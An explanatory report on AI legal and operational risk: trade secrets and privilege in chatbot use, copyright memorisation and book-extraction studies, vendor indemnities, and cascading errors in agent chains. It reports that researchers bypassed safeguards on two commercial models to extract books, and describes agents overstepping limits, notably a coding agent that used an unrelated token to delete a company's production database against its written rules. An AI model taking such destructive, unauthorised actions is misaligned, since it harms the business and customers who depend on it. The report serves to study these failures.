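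In *Trinidad v. OpenAI* (January 2026), a federal court in California rejected a trade secret claim by a user who had entered the supposed secrets into ChatGPT, because the user hadn't taken reasonable measures to keep them secret. The case is a weak guide to what happens when an employee leaks an employer's secret, because Trinidad was both the owner of the information and the person who entered it. A manufacturer that forbade staff from entering secrets into unapproved chatbots, trained them and supplied an approved tool could argue that it took reasonable measures and one employee ignored them. That argument would be much weaker if managers did nothing despite knowing that everyone used personal accounts.

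In *United States v. Heppner* (February 2026), Judge Jed Rakoff in New York ruled that prosecutors could use reports that Bradley Heppner, a former finance executive charged with fraud, had prepared about his defence with Anthropic's Claude and later given to his lawyers. Legal privilege, which lets people keep their communications with lawyers out of court, didn't cover the reports. Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner couldn't expect confidentiality because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on users' conversations and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. The separate protection for material prepared for litigation didn't apply either, because his lawyers hadn't asked him to do the work. Rakoff indicated that the answer might differ if they had.

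In the same month, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a self-represented claimant's ChatGPT material in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the Michigan decision concerned litigation material, which usually loses its protection only if it reaches an opponent or is likely to, and because someone without a lawyer has to prepare the case alone. Neither decision settles whether a company loses privilege when an employee pastes its lawyer's advice into a chatbot. Under US law, a company's management normally decides whether to give up its privilege, so a junior employee's mistake might not forfeit it, but the company may have to argue this in court.

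Because both confidentiality and reasonable measures depend on the relationship with the provider, the type of account may change the legal outcome. Consumer terms often let the provider train on conversations unless the user objects. Business contracts commonly rule this out by default and require the provider to keep the customer's data confidential. An engineer who enters a formula through a business account could therefore leave the employer in a much better legal position than if the engineer had entered it into the same model through a consumer account. Taiwan's 2023 government guidelines also distinguish between systems. They forbid staff from giving confidential information to generative AI, but can allow it for closed models on the government's own premises, depending on how secret the information is.

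Dragos's results may also change what courts consider reasonable. A company that bought zero data retention through an aggregator in early 2026 could fairly say it had relied on a standard commercial promise. That argument will be harder to make in 2027 for a company that sends its most valuable formula the same way without asking which providers will see it.

### Proving where a secret escaped

Suppose a paint manufacturer's engineer puts a formula into an AI assistant, and a year later a rival sells nearly identical paint. The manufacturer has to show that the rival obtained the formula improperly. The rival may have developed the paint independently or analysed a tin from a shop, both of which are lawful. Even if the manufacturer finds its prompt in the rival's files, it may not know which of the companies that handled the prompt leaked it.

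If five companies handled a leaked prompt and nothing distinguishes them, each is only 20% likely to be the source of the leak, while a civil court normally requires more than 50%. According to a commentary published by RUSI, a British security think tank, customers in AI supply chains may also lack the bargaining power or technical visibility to look beyond their direct supplier.

Zero data retention can make a leak harder for the owner to trace. A provider that has deleted a prompt may have no record of whether the prompt arrived, where it was forwarded or who was connected to the server at the time. A customer that uses the setting therefore needs its own record of what it sent and when. Dragos also recommends planting fake credentials in real prompts, so that any use of one reveals a leak. This works for passwords and keys, but not for information such as a formula, which a rival can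 use without being detected.

Another option is to reduce the number of companies that can read the prompt. In private inference, the prompt travels encrypted to a protected machine, and only the code running inside can read it. The hardware signs a certificate identifying that code, which customers and auditors can check (Miller, 2026, *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*). An aggregator that only passes on the encrypted text could then be ruled out as the source of a leak. Miller reports that OpenAI was testing the technique in November 2026. The technique doesn't guarantee confidentiality, since Phala offers only private inference and still reported a breach.

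A contract can spare the owner much of the work of tracing a leak. If the first supplier agrees to be liable for every company it passes prompts to, the owner only has to show that the leak happened somewhere in that chain, and the supplier can pursue whoever was at fault. But many AI contracts limit compensation to about a year's fees and exclude lost profits. A manufacturer that pays $2,000 a year for an AI service could recover very little for a formula worth millions. It could also sue the engineer, who probably couldn't cover the loss.

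The outcome changes if the secret belonged to someone else. Suppose a customer had given the manufacturer the formula under a confidentiality agreement that forbade sharing it with outside services. The customer could then sue the manufacturer for breaking the agreement by sending the prompt, without having to prove which AI company had leaked the formula.

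## When does a model reproduce protected works, and who is liable?

Company secrets reach an AI system when someone enters them or gives an agent access to them. Published books, songs and code usually get in earlier, when a developer trains a model on them. Copyright lets the owner of such a work control copying, with exceptions, but it protects only the expression, not facts or ideas. A model trained on a thousand cookbooks can explain how to make a white sauce, but its output may infringe copyright if it repeats a page from one of them. The model can repeat that page from its weights only through memorisation, which means storing passages of training data in a form that lets it reproduce them nearly word for word.

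### Why models memorise some passages

Training on a song's lyrics once changes a model's weights only a little, but if hundreds of websites carry the lyrics, the same adjustment happens hundreds of times. Suppose this raises the probability of each correct next token to 99%. The chance of reproducing 50 tokens exactly is then $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. At 90% per token, it is about 0.5%, so a small difference in how well a model has learned a text can determine whether the model reproduces it.

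In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues measured memorisation in a family of open models. The models completed more passages when the training data contained more copies of them, and a tenfold increase in model size raised the share completed by about 19 percentage points. An odd line of verse follows no pattern, so a model can predict it reliably only by storing it. This makes distinctive text the best evidence of memorisation, since any good model of English can finish a cliché without having stored it.

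Researchers usually test for memorisation by extraction, getting the model to output the stored text. According to Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, the shortest match they normally accept is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Shorter matches may be coincidence. A failed extraction is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised the text, because the tester may simply not have managed to extract it.

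Extraction tests measure what a determined person can obtain, not what a model produces in response to ordinary requests, such as help with an email. Michael Aerni and colleagues studied ordinary requests in 2024 and found that up to 15% of the text from popular chatbots matched snippets on the internet, considerably more than in human writing. But they counted any match of at least 50 characters, about eight to ten words, so stock phrases probably account for much of the overlap.

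### Thirteen books and four commercial models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested whether the safeguards on commercial models prevent extraction. In August and September 2025 they tried to recover thirteen books, eleven of them under US copyright, from four models. The only text they supplied from each book was a short opening passage. Their score is the share of the book that the model reproduced in the right order, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their results for the first Harry Potter novel.

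| Model | Share recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the main run | Did the researchers have to bypass safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 | Yes |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of George Orwell's *1984*, which is still under copyright in the United States, and of two older novels that aren't. Most other attempts recovered 10% or less, though even Grok's 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* came to about 3,700 words. All four models failed at the first step with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance, and with a novel published after their training, included as a check on the method.

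The researchers chose mostly books that an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, was known to have memorised heavily, so the results don't show how much of a typical book is recoverable. They also used different settings for each model and mainly reported the most successful run, so the table can't be used to rank the models.

The researchers notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing their findings. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice; the paper mentions no acknowledgement from xAI, which makes Grok. By late November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, which may have been an ordinary retirement. The method still worked on some of the systems when the 90 days ended.

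### What a recovered passage proves

Another study, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after some extra training. Cooper, who co-wrote the study of the four commercial models, argues that this figure is invalid. It counts any five-word match, such as "two cups on the table", and pools the matches from 100 attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the excerpts, so a model could produce some matches by rearranging words from the prompt.

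The study never ran its measure on books the models couldn't have seen, which would have shown how many matches were accidental. In one of its comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-4o got its extra training from synthetic stories instead of real books and still scored 19.4% on *The Handmaid's Tale*. The study described that comparison's results as "near-zero extraction". Cooper co-invented a competing measure and so has a stake in this dispute, but readers can check Cooper's objections against the study's published code. Cooper accepts that the study's longest passages, of up to about 460 words, are genuine, and thinks it very plausible that extra training could reveal a lot of hidden memorisation.

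Prospective claimants had asked Cooper about using the study in court. The note warns them against treating memorisation, extraction and market substitution as the same thing. Memorisation concerns what the weights hold, while extraction concerns what the model outputs. Market substitution, which matters in US law, depends on whether people could use the output instead of buying the work. If testers can assemble a book only from thousands of scattered fragments, and need the original to put them in order, the output is not a substitute for the book.

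The results for the four commercial models are much stronger evidence that the weights hold particular books. They don't show that ordinary customers receive pages of Harry Potter. Extracting 95.8% of a novel cost $120, much more than buying a copy. Cost is a weaker objection for Gemini, where extracting 76.8% cost $2.44, though nearly a quarter of the text was missing.

The researchers' 50-token threshold is the length at which coincidence becomes implausible, but copying less than that is not necessarily safe for users. A court asks whether the copied part is protected expression, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2009, in *Infopaq*, that even eleven words can qualify.

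### Is the model itself a copy?

If a model's weights contain a copy of a book under copyright law, the developer may infringe by making or distributing the model, even if filters stop users from seeing any of the book's text. US courts can order the destruction of infringing copies, which might include the model.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich I Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT reproduce well-known song lyrics. According to Mondaq's *AI training meets copyright law*, the court held that both the outputs and the lyrics memorised in GPT-4 and GPT-4o were unauthorised reproductions, even if the models store the lyrics only as probability values. EU law allows copying for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns), but the court held that this exception covers temporary copies made for analysis, not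 lasting copies in the finished model.

Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the judges drew broad conclusions about training from selected screenshots of outputs. The objection is fair about training in general, but for the songs in the case, long verbatim lyrics in answer to a simple request are good evidence of memorisation unless the chatbot looked them up. The judgment was under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026).

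A week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images over Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image model. Getty had dropped its claim about the training because the training took place outside the UK, and argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" imported into the country. The court found that the model's weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*), and held that an article that contains no copy can't be an infringing copy.

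The two rulings conflict less on the technical question than commentators often suggest, because Getty never claimed that the model stored its pictures, as Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out. The judge in London therefore didn't have to weigh evidence of extraction like GEMA's. Getty's appeal is about whether a model must store a copy to count as an infringing copy. The case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

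US courts haven't yet decided whether a model is a copy of the works it was trained on. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) predicts that they will take a practical approach and find a copy of a work in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract. Lemley has represented AI companies in several of these cases, but the prediction doesn't obviously favour them. By this test, Gemini 2.5 Pro probably contained a copy of Harry Potter and none of *The Duchess War*. Claude is a harder case, because someone first had to defeat its safeguards. Oddly, the test also means that a model could become a copy without any change to its weights if someone found an easier way to extract the text. Lemley and Cooper call the result unsatisfying as policy.

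### One song in 176 attempts

When GEMA sued Suno, an American company whose model generates music, the Munich court had to decide how easy extraction must be. GEMA's staff entered the original lyrics of six songs with a title and a style, but no melody. They had to enter the same prompt 176 times to get the disputed version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan". The other four songs took between 4 and 14 attempts.

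The court ruled largely for GEMA on 31 July 2026. PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case* reports that the court compared storage in the model's weights to MP3 compression, which also discards detail. It rejected the part of the claim based on the right to make works available to the public at a time each person chooses, because someone who must try 176 prompts can't choose the time. The judges instead found a violation of the more general right of communication to the public. They also held Suno responsible for the outputs, because the prompts were too open-ended to determine the music.

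The court reasoned that a service with 2.21 million visitors in one month would have a significant effect on the market even if only one in 176 prompts produced a similar song. That overstates what the test showed, because GEMA's rate applies to people who paste in a song's lyrics, and most visitors presumably don't. The judgment isn't final.

### What Europe's highest court may decide

A chatbot can also reproduce an article it has not memorised, by fetching it from the web while writing an answer. The Court of Justice of the European Union is considering this in *Like Company v Google*, its first case on generative AI. A Hungarian publisher complains that Google's Gemini reused its news articles. The publisher relies on a right that EU law gives press publishers over online use of their publications.

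In an opinion delivered on 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges of the Court of Justice of the European Union, wrote that a chatbot is allowed to repeat the facts in an article. Its answer may infringe the publisher's right if the system got round a paywall or similar barrier to reach the article, or if the answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The provider is liable when such use is inherent in its business model or when it hasn't taken credible and effective measures against it, according to the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). This rule is useful for accountability because it makes a provider's liability depend partly on its precautions.

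The publisher's own example is weak because the details Gemini invented, which make its summary unreliable, can also make it harder to call a copy. The publisher's article reported a singer's wish to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), Gemini's summary added a pool 25 metres long and a public controversy, neither of which was in the article. Szpunar thought the summary probably didn't infringe.

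Szpunar also considers training generally lawful under the exception for text and data mining, which looks hard to reconcile with the Munich rulings. But in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) warns that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional. He advises the court not to answer the questions about training because nothing suggests that Google trained on these articles. If the judges agree, their ruling may leave the Munich question open. His opinion doesn't bind them, and they had not ruled by early December 2026.

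### Fair use in the United States

American developers mostly rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 two federal judges in California accepted the defence for training language models, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Anthropic still agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion, because the judge in *Bartz* held that downloading pirated books was not fair use. In *Kadrey* the judge stressed that the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books.

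Neither group of authors had shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Ahmed and colleagues provide such evidence, but only for particular books and models. The Munich court applied US law to Suno's training and rejected fair use, distinguishing both cases because they lacked this evidence. No American court has to follow its reading.

Thomson Reuters won its case against Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal research service on summaries from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw database. The trial judge rejected fair use mainly because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw, and an appeals court upheld Thomson Reuters' win on 29 September 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). The precedent is strongest against developers who train on a competitor's material to sell a competing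 product.

A company that defeats a copyright claim over training can still face claims over its model's outputs. In 2025 judges in New York refused to dismiss claims by the *New York Times* and by authors that OpenAI's models produce text substantially similar to theirs. A California court had earlier rejected the much broader theory that every output of a model trained on a book infringes the book's copyright, so claimants have to identify particular outputs.

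### When the user didn't know

Suppose the furniture shop asks a chatbot for a short poem about autumn and prints the result in its newsletter. The poem is actually twelve lines by a living poet. The shop has copied and distributed her work, and in most countries it is still liable for infringement even if it didn't know, though it may have to pay less.

In the United States, the shop is liable even if it didn't know it was infringing. A poet who registered her copyright in time can claim statutory damages of $750 to $30,000 for the work without proving a loss, though a court can reduce this to $200 if the shop had no reason to suspect infringement. A German court can order the shop to stop even if it was blameless, but awards damages only if the shop acted intentionally or negligently. In both countries, the shop may also have to withdraw the newsletter. The chatbot's provider may be liable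 too, especially under the Munich court's approach to simple prompts, but that doesn't release the shop, whose name is on the newsletter.

Professionals risk more because their work is more expensive to withdraw. Redesigning a half-finished building, for example, costs far more than replacing a poem. Law360's *AI-Powered Architects Must Be Wary Of IP Risks* reports experts' warnings that AI-generated plans could infringe copyright if they mimic existing designs.

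Code poses a different risk, because much of it is free to use only under certain conditions. The MIT licence requires anyone who passes on a substantial part of the code to keep the copyright notice. The GPL generally requires a company that distributes a program containing GPL code to offer the program's source code under the same licence. If an AI assistant reproduces such code without its notice, the programmer may not know that these conditions apply. The company could then breach a licence it has never seen, and may have to replace the code or publish its own.

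### What vendors promise to pay

In September 2023 Microsoft offered business customers an indemnity, promising to defend them against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants and to pay any resulting judgment or settlement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises before the end of that year. The customer remains liable even though the AI company covers the cost, so the poet can still sue the shop and obtain an order against it. The promises also mainly covered paying business customers, so an employee using a free account would be unprotected.

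The exclusions in these indemnities matter most. OpenAI's terms in 2025 withdrew the indemnity if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, ignored or switched off filtering or citation features, had no right to use the material it entered, or modified the output. The last exclusion is severe because people are usually advised to edit chatbot output. If the shop changed two lines of the poem, OpenAI could have argued that the indemnity no longer applied, even though the copied lines came from the model. Anthropic's terms also excluded claims arising from a customer's changes.

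GitHub's indemnity for its coding assistant, Copilot, applied only if the customer turned on a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. An administrator who turned the filter off to get more suggestions could therefore have ended the company's cover without telling the legal department. Indemnities also commonly require the customer to report a claim promptly and let the vendor control the defence.

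The shop may not have a contract with the model's developer. If it got the poem through another firm's newsletter software, the developer made its promise to that firm, and the shop can rely only on what the firm promised it. The shop also needs evidence that the lines came from the model and not from an employee who copied them out of a book. A saved prompt and the unedited answer would provide it.

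## How does one error spread through a chain of agent actions?

A cascading error is a mistake at one step that later steps use as if it were correct. An invented citation does no damage until somebody relies on it, but an agent can rely on its own mistake within seconds. If the agent has credentials to change records or send money, other systems may then act on the mistake too.

Suppose the furniture shop uses an agent to keep its catalogue current. A supplier emails that it will stop making the Linden sofa in blue. The agent summarises this as "Linden sofa discontinued" and saves the note. It then works from the note rather than the email, and marks all four colours as unavailable. The shop's order software, an ordinary program, cancels 60 open orders for the sofa. The payment system issues refunds, and a second agent writes 60 apologies. Nobody at the shop notices the error until a customer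 rings on Monday to ask why the sofa was discontinued.

Only the summary was wrong. Each later action was reasonable given the information available, so a reviewer who checked the cancellations against the catalogue would approve them. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that accidents can arise from interactions even when every component works as designed, so checking each component can't replace checking the whole system. It proposes putting some of the whole-system checks at the handoffs between agents. The shop can restore the catalogue in a minute, but it can't unsend the emails, and some customers will have bought a sofa elsewhere.

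No crash alerted an engineer before Monday's phone call, and such delays are typical. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for systems of several agents, reports that faulty runs often finish without any hard error signal.

Errors also spread through automated systems that don't use AI agents. In December 2021, an automated program meant to make Amazon's network more reliable caused many of the company's systems to behave unexpectedly. The resulting surge of traffic cut customers off from its cloud services, Fortune (2021) reported. But an AI agent chooses its steps as it runs, so listing in advance everything a wrong premise might set off is harder than with ordinary automation.

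### Small error rates over many steps

If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$ and a single error spoils the job, an $n$-step job succeeds with probability $p^n$. An agent that gets 99% of steps right therefore completes a 100-step job only 37% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right completes it 90% of the time.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
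|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore do jobs about ten times as long with the same overall success rate. This difference can be easy to miss in a short trial. Over ten steps, an agent with a 1% error rate per step succeeds about 90% of the time and one with a 0.1% error rate succeeds about 99% of the time, and both may look good enough.

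Checking has the same effect as a better agent. If a step goes wrong with probability $e$, and a check catches and repairs a share $d$ of the errors before they take effect, the job succeeds with probability

$$\bigl(1 - e(1-d)\bigr)^n .$$

With a 1% error rate and a check that catches 90% of errors, 0.1% of steps go wrong unnoticed, and a 100-step job again succeeds about 90% of the time. This assumes the check catches errors before they take effect. Monday's phone call caught the shop's error too late to prevent any of the damage. A check that wrongly stops 2% of correct steps will also interrupt the average 100-step job about twice unnecessarily, and employees who get used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss a real one.

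*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents that work side by side on parts of one job. If any uncaught error spoils the result, $n$ agents can fail up to $n$ times as often as one agent. Five agents with a 2% error rate each would spoil 9.6% of jobs. A coordinator that caught 80% of their errors would bring this back down to about 2%. The paper's theorem assumes that errors are independent and that the coordinator is equally likely to catch each one.

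### Where the arithmetic misleads

Agents can often correct themselves. A coding agent that mistypes a file name gets an error message and tries again, but $p^n$ counts the whole job as failed. The formula therefore underestimates the chance of success in work with quick feedback, such as programming with automatic tests. It fits the catalogue better, because nothing there signalled the mistake.

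Errors also tend to cluster in the same jobs. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its steps wrong and each job has ten steps. If the errors are independent, only about 35% of jobs are error-free. But if the errors all come from the 10% of jobs that the agent misread at the start, 90% of jobs are error-free and every step in the rest is wrong. Assuming independence in the second case would understate both the number of error-free jobs and the number of errors in each failed job.

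Correlation between checkers' misses only lets more errors through. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors independently, 1% of errors get past both. If they miss the same errors, the second checker adds nothing and 10% get through. When each checker misses a share $m$ and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that passes both is $m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$. With the same 10% miss rate, a correlation of 0.5 gives 5.5%, halfway between these two cases. Two copies of one model that both read the saved note about the Linden sofa would probably both approve the cancellations, but an employee who opened the supplier's email might not.

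The formula also gives every error the same weight. A 20% chance of a clumsy sentence that costs $5 to fix is an expected loss of $1, while a 0.1% chance of deleting a database worth $1 million is an expected loss of $1,000. An agent that makes fewer errors may therefore be more dangerous if its errors can do more damage.

### When agents pass work to one another

Much of the research on multi-agent failures builds on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025). For an early version, expert annotators examined five software frameworks on 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). The later dataset has 1,642 records of runs from seven frameworks. The researchers sorted the failures into 14 types in three groups: badly specified tasks and roles, misunderstandings between agents, and missing or faulty checks.

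According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), the study concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures, because a badly organised group of capable agents can still fail. The models in that study are now old, but *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to newer ones working on diagnostic investigations. It found consistently fewer failures with Google's Gemini 3 Flash than with the two other models it compared, so better models do help, at least within one design. In the same experiments, failed verification strongly predicted that the whole task would fail, as expected from the arithmetic of detection.

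*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two cases from a forecasting experiment in which checks between agents failed. In one, the later stages of a pipeline committed to a confident probability without checking that the earlier stages had found any substantial evidence. In the other, agents criticised one another's answers, and the pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. Agreement among five agents after such a discussion may therefore be little better as evidence than one agent's answer.

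Repetition makes an error more likely to spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false claim in the first agent's instructions and measured the share of agents that adopted it. In chain-shaped systems, the claim passed from one agent to the next. The paper's model treats each mention by an earlier agent as another chance for the next agent to adopt the claim. If three agents mention it and each mention has a 20% chance of succeeding, the next agent's chance of adopting it is $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%. All three mentions may come from one source, just as several people can cite an invented book that none of them has seen.

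*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these studies, compared 260 configurations of single agents and teams on six tests, including web browsing, financial analysis and software engineering. Teams whose members worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, while those with a central coordinator amplified them by a factor of 4.4. These figures count errors in the records of the runs. Teams failed at whole tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents.

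Whether a team of agents did better than a single agent depended mostly on the task. Teams did up to 80.8% better on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, but 39% to 70% worse on planning, where each step depends on the previous one. Once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time, adding others tended to make the results worse.

There is also evidence that errors can shrink as they pass through a chain. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains in which models revised one another's answers. In chains of three models, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later models seem to have removed some true statements along with the false ones. Each model saw the original question and every earlier answer, so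 correction was much easier than for the shop's agent, which reread only its own note. The models also used no tools, so an early error could not cause damage before a later model corrected it.

Whether an error grows or shrinks depends on each agent and on what it receives. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how individual agents respond to errors in their input and used the results to predict how vulnerable the whole system would be. The correlation between predicted and observed rankings averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. A deployer could use such measurements to find the agent that amplifies errors most and put a check right after it. The experiments covered only knowledge and reasoning questions and one family of models, Qwen, so agents acting on live systems may behave differently.

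### Reliable agents and merely accurate ones

The per-step success rate in these formulas is an average, which can hide how an agent behaves from one run to the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task several times and scored consistency as the average of $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task. An agent that always succeeds at the same half of the tasks scores 1, while an agent with an even chance on every task scores 0, even though both succeed half the time. The first is much easier to deploy, because the shop can find out which tasks it fails and keep those for staff.

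Consistency is one of twelve measures in the study. Others test whether an agent still works when tools fail or a request is reworded, and whether its stated confidence predicts its success. Across 15 models released over 24 months and tested on two benchmarks, reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much more. The tests predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

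Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left safety out of the overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still get an excellent average.

### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026. On 2 March, customers saw incorrect delivery times when they put items in their carts. Business Insider's *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool* reports that Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders and that an internal review named its AI tool Q as one of the primary contributors. Amazon reportedly lost a further 6.3 million orders in a separate outage on 5 March (Canadian Occupational Safety, *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*).

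The Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* reported on a briefing note for the meeting. The note described a "trend of incidents" over recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each faulty change could affect many systems, and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. According to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), the newspaper reported that someone deleted the reference to generative AI before the meeting.

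Amazon disputed much of this. It said that only one of the incidents reviewed at the meeting involved AI tools. In that incident, it said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. None of the incidents involved AI-written code or the company's cloud business, AWS.

In December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, an Amazon coding agent, make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to the Financial Times. Amazon blamed the incident on an access setting an employee had misconfigured, and later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, GeekWire reported.

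| Incident | Reported effect | Reported role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025, an AWS cost calculator in one Chinese region | 13-hour interruption | Kiro deleted the environment (Financial Times); the cause was a user's error (Amazon) |
| 2 March 2026, shopping site | About 120,000 lost orders | Q was a primary contributor (Business Insider) |
| 5 March 2026, shopping site | About 6.3 million lost orders | No specific role reported; Amazon blames a faulty software deployment |

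If the reports are right, the 2 March incident must be the one in which Amazon admits AI played a part. It accounts for only about 2% of the lost orders in the table, so headlines that attribute millions of lost orders to AI go well beyond the evidence.

The remaining accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's statement covers outages over about a week, while the briefing note covered several months. An AI tool can also assist with a change without writing any of the code. But the accounts do contradict each other about approvals. The Financial Times reported that the note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes, and Amazon says it introduced no such rule.

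Amazon also says the cause of the AI-related incident was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems let a user's error spread further than it should have. The failure to contain the error helps explain the size of the outage. But the claim that the cause was unrelated to AI is hard to accept, because by Amazon's own account the engineer's error began with advice from an AI tool. An engineer who read the old wiki page directly might have made the same mistake, but might also have noticed the page's age. Amazon hasn't said whether the tool showed where its advice came from.

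A human engineer in the middle of this chain could have checked the advice but acted on it instead, so the wrong premise affected the live site.

Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to document changes more fully, get additional approvals and pass automated reliability checks. Business Insider's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that the earlier incidents involved inadequate safeguards and changes that bypassed authorisation requirements. With those weaknesses, a mistake made by a person working without AI could have spread just as far.

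### PocketOS and the nine-second deletion

The chain was much shorter at PocketOS, the software company whose coding agent deleted its production database. On Friday 24 April 2026 the agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a separate area for testing. It found credentials that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes what followed.

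To delete the volume, the agent needed a token, a digital key for Railway's systems. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's systems deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume turned out to hold the live database.

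A person who deleted the same volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Deletions through the API had no such delay, according to Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's account of the incident. Railway's safeguard against human mistakes was therefore missing from the route an agent was most likely to take.

The backups disappeared too, because Railway kept them in the same volume as the data. If two copies each have a 1% chance of loss in a year, the chance of losing both is 0.01% if the losses are independent, but 1% if whatever destroys one also destroys the other. The written safeguards had the same flaw. Crane says that both Cursor's instructions and PocketOS's project rules prohibited destructive actions. But both relied on the same model to follow them, so one lapse was enough to defeat them. Brinsa observes that the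 agent broke its written rules without exceeding its access.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived at car rental firms that no longer had a record of their bookings. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some new clients were missing from the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

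Railway also kept off-site copies for disaster recovery, and the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Railway had restored the data by 27 April, apparently in full. At that time, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API and also delays the deletion of backups.

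Crane wrote that every Railway token gave full access and that nothing warned him of this. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the setup process didn't make the right choice obvious. His reply answers only part of the complaint, because those limits restrict where a token works. Crane also wanted to restrict what a token could do, so that one for managing domains could never delete data.

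The compounding formula explains little about PocketOS. The size of the loss depended on the token, the missing delay and the location of the backups, and a better model would not have changed any of these. A more reliable model would have made the first mistake less likely, though Crane points out that he was already using Anthropic's flagship model.

### Why lists of incidents don't give a failure rate

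*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of tasks agents carried out over the same period. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if agents carried out a million tasks, and about one in 5.3 million if they carried out a billion. A longer list next year could mean only that more people were using agents.

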